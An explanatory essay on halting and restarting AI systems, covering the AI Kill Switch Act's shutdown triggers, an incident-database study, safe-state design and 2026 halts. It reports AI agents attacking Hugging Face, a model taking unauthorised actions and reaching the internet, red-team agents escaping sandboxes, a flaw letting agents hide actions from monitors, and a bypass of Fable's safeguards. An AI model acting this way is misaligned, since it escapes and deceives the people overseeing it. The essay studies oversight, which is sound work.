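The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would be the first American law to give a public authority power over AI systems in operation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In early October, Perez reported that the bill had been referred to a House subcommittee but not enacted.

In a draft dated 13 July, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers a company that meets three conditions:

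- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Read literally, the last condition could exclude a new model because it earned nothing the year before, unless regulators treat successive models as one system. A company that only publishes models for download might also fall outside the definition. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year afterwards, and could use those updates to close both gaps.

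A covered company would need the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger, after determining that one of the following had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
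- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These triggers would treat similar failures differently. If a faulty update made an agent delete files at a thousand companies, the damage would have to average $100,000 per company before the Secretary could act. If a malicious web page took over a few agents, the Secretary might be able to act immediately, because the agents would be pursuing a goal their operator did not intend.

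The draft excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could reply that it ended when the agents left the test environment. The draft predates Hugging Face's public disclosure by three days, so it may not have been written with such a case in mind.

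Nothing in the draft would stop a fleet automatically. The Secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determine that an incident had occurred, and then issue an order. The company would carry it out "as soon as practicable". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no direct access to developers' servers. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident they knew about. Agents could finish before then, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than a week.

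Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the required controls and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. $20 million is about two weeks of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, and under four hours of revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The government could also ask a court to enforce a shutdown order.

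Another clause weakens the duty to keep the controls working. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch three weeks later. The draft does not expressly require regular drills, which would reveal such defects earlier.

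A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave its use to the companies. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to advance it on 16 September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

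The objection blocked only the faster route to passage, but the bill already had poor prospects. The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no movement on it or on two other AI bills, one of which would ban superintelligence. Paul's concern about breadth applies less to the House bill, because its cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most medical software.

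Two failed California bills each came closer to the market rule in one respect. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to state in advance the conditions for a full shutdown. The PAUSE Act would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying if a user gave two credible signs of a personal crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. Like the market rule, it had a numerical trigger, an automatic halt and a condition for restarting, but it would have stopped one conversation rather than a fleet.

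| Measure | Status | Who decides to stop | Automatic halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Person overseeing the system | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | European Commission | No |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | In force | Head of any central government agency | No |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | Developer, provider or state agency | Not required |
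| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In a House subcommittee in early October 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | No |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Fast-track attempt blocked on 16 September 2026 | Company | Not in Kennedy's description |
| California's S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developer, under conditions stated in advance | Not required |
| California's PAUSE Act | Not enacted | Preset rule, then a human moderator | Yes, for one conversation |

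### What has stopped harmful AI systems so far

Perez also studied how often anyone stopped an AI system that was causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents. Perez removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm and found that nothing had stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%.

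Companies made 76 of the 241 stops by withdrawing or suspending their own systems. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34 by cutting systems off. Only 32 came from a technical control that acted within the system as the harm occurred, and these are the closest to an automatic halt.

The 80% figure does not mean that pausing would have helped with four in five harmful systems. Some harm was over in an instant, as when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016. Perez did not count a system as stopped if it was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. The database also contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a fault that was caught quickly.

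The classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they would have agreed in roughly 63% by chance because most cases involved no stop. (The 63% follows from the Cohen's kappa of 0.46 that Perez reports.) Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had set before settling the full dataset. He also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the classification of five.

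He also asked what was missing in the 632 incidents where a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. In 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use, and in the other 126, someone would have had to build it. This split depends heavily on one coding rule, which treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because no law provided an adequate remedy.

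For systems that acted with little supervision, the pattern reversed, and the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, which is far too few to conclude much about fleets. The cases therefore seem to offer only weak evidence that companies running AI agents need better controls more than new laws.

### Pausing development is a separate proposal

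Some calls for a "pause" in AI are about building more capable models, not about the agents already at work. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. He also proposed coordinating checkpoints, which are levels of capability that companies would agree not to pass until they met certain conditions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day.

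A checkpoint resembles a market threshold because companies would agree on it in advance. But it would respond to what a new model can do in tests, and the resulting pause in development might last months while every released copy kept running. Halting a fleet for 15 minutes would stop those copies without delaying the next model. Checkpoints also require rival companies to trust that the others have stopped, while a company can halt its own agents without such an agreement.

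Company policies mostly deal with development and release. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay both "as needed" in some competitive situations, and OpenAI's commits it to halt further development of a model at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Perez found nothing in these policies or Google DeepMind's about halting a model that is already running.

The two kinds of pause overlap inside AI companies, where developing a model involves running it as an agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running as part of a test, so pausing the test would have stopped them. In August 2026 OpenAI paused the internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued the rest of the model's development. Such a pause can prevent harm from agents under test, but it doesn't stop agents that customers are using.

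### Whether partial reach is enough

Perez argues that a single kill switch cannot govern agents whose parts belong to different companies. A developer also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If a halt is worthwhile only when it reaches every copy, this objection is decisive.

It is less persuasive if the aim is to reduce harm. When agents work independently and do similar damage, stopping 60% of them prevents about 60% of the harm still to come. When they pass harmful instructions to one another, a partial halt can do better than that. Stopping a randomly chosen share s of the fleet lowers the reproduction number, R, to

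R × (1 − s)

The spread dies out if the result is below 1, which requires s to be greater than 1 − 1/R. With R at 1.5, stopping just over a third of the agents is enough. If half of them stop, R falls to 0.75, and each compromised agent still running leads on average to three more before the spread ends. With R at 4, more than three-quarters of the agents would have to stop.

This calculation assumes that the agents mix freely and that a stopped agent passes nothing on. Neither assumption held in the attack on Hugging Face, because agents could still read what stopped agents had already posted on the message board. Closing the board would have ended every agent's access to it at once. Perez notes that none of the laws he surveyed deals with such channels.

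Stopping more of a fleet requires companies to cooperate quickly. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it, though they had no legal duty to do so. One participant later called the group a coalition of the willing that could not force anybody to act, because they would have quit. Perez would instead require every company whose help would be needed to stop the agents to agree on a plan before the agents start work. He would also let the responsible agency order cloud and other infrastructure companies to cut off dangerous agents in an emergency. These orders would have time limits and be reviewed promptly.

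A halt that reaches only some agents is most useful against accidents. A business whose purchasing agent malfunctions doesn't want to avoid the halt, and it probably rents its model from one of a few large companies. Someone who wants to do damage can download a model beforehand and run it where no developer can stop it. The services under attack would then have to block the agents, as Hugging Face did.

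## Stopping safely and starting again

When an exchange halts trading, it leaves no trade half done. Sellers still own their shares, buyers still have their money, and unfilled orders can wait, although some people lose by waiting. An AI agent, by contrast, may have sent a payment without recording it, copied half a customer database to a new server, or driven a car into the middle of a junction. Stopping it there can do harm, so its operator has to plan for a safe state, a condition in which being stopped causes no further harm.

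Stopping older machines suddenly can also cause harm. Perez describes escalators that slow to a stop within 60 inches in ordinary use but stop immediately when someone presses the emergency button, which can make riders fall. In a chemical plant that holds hot material under pressure, suddenly cutting the power can cause the leak that the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. The plant's automatic safety system commonly moves it towards a safe state if power or a control signal fails. An agent could work similarly if its permission to act expired every few minutes unless the operator renewed it. A lost connection would then stop the agent instead of leaving it running unsupervised.

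### Four ways to stop

| Option | What the agent does | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Takes no further action | The next action could do serious harm | Half-finished work |
| Finish the current step | Completes the action it has begun and starts no other | Steps are short and hard to reverse halfway | The step itself may be the harmful one |
| Fall back to limited functions | Keeps some abilities, such as reading files, and loses the rest | Other people depend on the agent | The remaining abilities may include the faulty one |
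| Hand over to a person | Passes the task on and waits | Few agents need help, and staff know the work | Too many agents ask at once |

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are paying invoices. Each invoice takes 60 seconds, and every copy is in the middle of one when the stop command arrives.

| Step | Time | Copies at this step | Result of stopping at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the invoice | 50 seconds | 8,333 | Nothing paid |
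| Send the payment | 2 seconds | 333 | The bank may or may not have paid |
| Record the payment | 3 seconds | 500 | Paid, but the accounts show the invoice as unpaid |
| Notify the supplier | 5 seconds | 833 | Paid and recorded, but the supplier doesn't know |

If the agents restart by paying every invoice still marked unpaid, they will pay 500 invoices twice, plus any of the 333 uncertain ones that the bank had accepted. At $2,000 an invoice, the double payments will total between $1 million and about $1.7 million.

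Letting every copy finish its invoice would avoid this but would release another 8,333 payments. If the operator stopped the agents because they were paying the wrong accounts, up to $16.7 million more could go to those accounts. It would be better to stop the copies that have not yet paid and give those that have paid three more seconds to record the payment. Someone would then have to ask the bank about the 333 copies that were in the middle of paying.

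The program around the AI model can do the recording without the model, which may be at fault. The bank can also refuse a second payment with the same invoice number, so a mistake at the restart leads to a rejected request instead of a lost $2,000. These precautions have to be in place before the halt. Perez, citing a survey of agent security, reports that many agents in use have no way to reverse their actions or complete them safely.

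Handing over to a person gets harder as the fleet grows. If each of the 10,000 copies needs three minutes of someone's attention, the work takes 500 hours, or ten hours for a staff of fifty.

### What happened when robotaxis stopped

What counts as a safe state depends heavily on the situation. In October 2023, for example, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is normally safer than staying stopped in a traffic lane, but the software had misjudged the collision.

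About three weeks later, California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and within days the company stopped its driverless cars in every other city. Cruise never reopened its driverless service to the public, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. The halt probably came too late to count as an emergency stop, but it prevented the same software from making the same mistake elsewhere.

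In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. According to the company, so many cars asked at once that staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it the next day.

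Asking a person was a sensible precaution for one car at one broken light. It failed in the power cut because many cars asked at once, and a fleet-wide halt of AI agents would, by design, create the same rush of requests. An operator that relies on handovers therefore needs enough staff for the busiest hour, or a fallback for agents that get no answer.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

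Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 is the clearest case so far of a developer stopping every copy of a model that customers were using. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities.

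An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The company did not do so. A written order followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), who writes about software, had a script send Fable a message about once a minute that evening. Fable still replied just before 9:58 p.m. and failed at 9:59.

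For this user, the stop came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order and about nine hours after the first demand. An exchange halts trading within a fraction of a second once the index crosses a threshold. Part of the delay was time people spent arguing, which a rule agreed in advance would have saved.

The government's order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the halt cut off everyone. To halt only some users or agents in an emergency, an operator needs to have sorted them into groups beforehand.

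Anthropic's other models kept running, and Willison received an error message with instructions to switch to an older one, Opus 4.8. A person could do that in seconds, but a program that called Fable by name would have failed unless its designer had prepared a substitute. By 27 June Fable had been offline for 15 days, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as deeply jarring for developers and other early users.

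Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day (confirmed in Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The outage lasted nearly 19 days.

Before the restart, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users get a weaker answer instead of none. The restart therefore had a clear condition, a repair for the specific fault, but the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

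The episode is better evidence about how a halt works than about how much it helps. Whether this halt prevented any harm is disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. The company had a strong commercial interest in that finding, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. In any case, the government was worried about what people might do with Fable, not about agents already doing damage.

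### The training pauses of August and September

AI companies have also paused their own work. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided for each workload whether it could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold (Fortune, 2026).

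OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays" in its research but gives no total. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. This expense continues after the restart, and a company that wanted to run AI agents cheaply might be reluctant to accept it.

Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, the model Mythos took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that Mythos had kept treating its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The company later cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

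OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This happened about a month after the company described its stronger isolation, so the first repairs had evidently missed something. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October.

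| Halt | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian | State regulator, then Cruise | All Cruise's driverless cars | Permanently, for the public service | Never met |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Power cut and a backlog of requests | Individual cars, then Waymo | San Francisco service | Until the next day | Waymo's judgement |
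| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Reported way round the safeguards | US government; Anthropic widened the scope | Two models, for all users | Two weeks for some Mythos users, nearly 19 days for Fable | New classifier and government approval |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face; concern about a new model's hacking ability | OpenAI | Some training and research use | Two weeks for the main training pause, longer for other work | Each workload meets new security rules |
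| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions in tests | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Anthropic's judgement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Model reached the internet | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Break-out tests and repairs |

People ordered all of these halts except the first stops by Waymo's cars. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes from receiving the alert to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI leaves the pause that follows to staff, although Nolan describes it as automatic. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown.

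Anthropic already has a smaller automatic stop. Its monitoring system blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends that task, and alerts a person. A needless stop interrupts only one task, which is probably why the company is willing to automate the decision.

### What frequent halts would cost

The most obvious drawback of stopping is lost work. Gary Barlet of Illumio said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that losing a model could disrupt business processes overnight, and that a switch used too readily or without clear standards could do economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that small companies would be more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models, while large ones can pay for alternatives. Both men work for firms that sell security products, but the June withdrawal supports their general point.

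The damage could be worse where the agent runs something that people need every hour. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) lists the close links between power grids, financial systems and other infrastructure among the objections to a kill switch. In a scenario from Perez, an agent diverts electricity away from the plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restore the water immediately, because the plants take days to recover. A halt might also stop a hospital's agent from ordering medicines when the staff who used to order them by hand have moved on.

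Frequent false halts also give people a reason to weaken the control. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about the emergency buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Companies that lose a day's work to a needless halt may likewise set their agents to switch to a model outside the halt's reach. If a halt reaches 90% of a fleet and the owners of a third of those agents make this change, the next halt will reach only 60%, and some of the agents that escape it may have the real fault.

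Tiers can reduce the loss from false alarms. If a limited mode keeps 80% of an agent's value, a false alarm loses a fifth as much as it would with a full stop, so the operator can accept five times as many for the same total loss. This works only if the limits cover the harmful action. Slowing an agent that is leaking passwords would help very little, since one leaked password may be enough to cause the harm.

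Exempting hospitals and infrastructure is a weaker answer, because an exempt agent with the same fault would keep running where it can do the most damage. It would be safer to keep these agents under the rule but give them a different safe state. A hospital's agent might still display records and suggest doses, but a nurse would have to approve every order. The hospital would need to practise this, as it does for power cuts, and keep enough trained staff to do it. The practice and staffing would cost money even if no halt ever happened, reducing the savings from using the agent.

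### What to know before restarting

An exchange can reopen after a fixed time because nobody has to find out why prices fell. The halt gives people time to think, and the reopening auction sets a new price. A timer also suits a fleet of agents paused for a problem that is likely to clear by itself, such as an overloaded website. A timer is useless after a bad update, because the agents will do the same thing when they restart 15 minutes later.

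For a fault of the second kind, the operator needs four pieces of information:

1. What caused the harm, or at least that the same conditions no longer produce it in tests.
2. Which tasks the halt interrupted, and how far each one had got.
3. What the agents left behind, such as scheduled jobs, messages to one another, or accounts they had created.
4. Whether the stop reached every copy, and whether it would work again.

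The first may take weeks to establish. Meanwhile the operator can restore limited functions that don't depend on the answer, as OpenAI did when it reopened a restricted way to run code.

Restarting a few copies first is a useful test, provided that they do enough work to reveal the fault. If a fault affects a share p of tasks, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the payment agents got one invoice in 1,000 wrong, and 100 copies restart with the fault still present. If each copy handles one invoice a minute, they complete 1,000 in ten minutes, with a 37% chance of making no errors. After 30 minutes and 3,000 invoices, that chance is 5%. As a rule of thumb, about 3/p tasks without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate has fallen below p.

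The calculation assumes that someone notices each error at once. If staff learn of wrong payments only when suppliers complain two weeks later, half an hour without a reported error doesn't show that the payments were correct, and they would have to check the test payments by hand.

A small test can also miss faults that appear only when many agents run together. In Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market, 300 agents crashed the market every time they read a fake headline, but an operator who restarted only 100 would probably have seen nothing wrong. It is therefore sensible to restart the agents in steps, perhaps 1%, 10%, 50% and then all, and to watch the whole fleet's behaviour at each step.

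### Avoiding a rush at the restart

Restarting in steps also keeps the copies from all resuming at once. Normally, 10,000 copies that each start a new invoice every minute send the bank about 167 payments a second. If they all resume together and begin by asking the bank about their last payment, it receives 10,000 requests in the first second or so, 60 times the usual rate. Some requests fail, the agents try again, and the failures may trigger another halt. If each copy instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the bank receives about 17 requests a second.

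The backlog needs a limit too. Suppose 8,000 invoices arrive each minute and the fleet can process 10,000. An hour's halt leaves 480,000 invoices waiting. The fleet can clear only 2,000 of these a minute while keeping up with new ones, so it needs four hours to catch up. Running extra copies of the agents would shorten the delay but might overload the bank. The operator could let the agents pay urgent invoices first and cancel tasks that no longer make sense, such as a lunch order still waiting at four o'clock. OpenAI set similar priorities in August, when it moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first.

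### Who decides

A mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart, which repeats the original harm, so it makes sense to let many people stop a fleet but only a few restart it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Hardly any law covers restarting AI systems. Perez found that none of the documents in his survey gives a complete account of when a stopped system may resume.

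When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it made the decision alone. It had first set teams of its own agents to break out of their research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these problems and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The test was serious, but that wording doesn't rule out routes that take more effort. OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders could not have objected beforehand.

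Outside checks were incomplete. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review was separate from the September incident, so this doesn't show that the restart was premature.

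Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies should slow down in predictable, verifiable ways instead of through "ad hoc decisions". The same could apply to restarts. A company could write its restart test before any halt and name someone outside the product team to confirm that the agents have passed it. Customers would also know in advance what a restart required, although not how long it would take.
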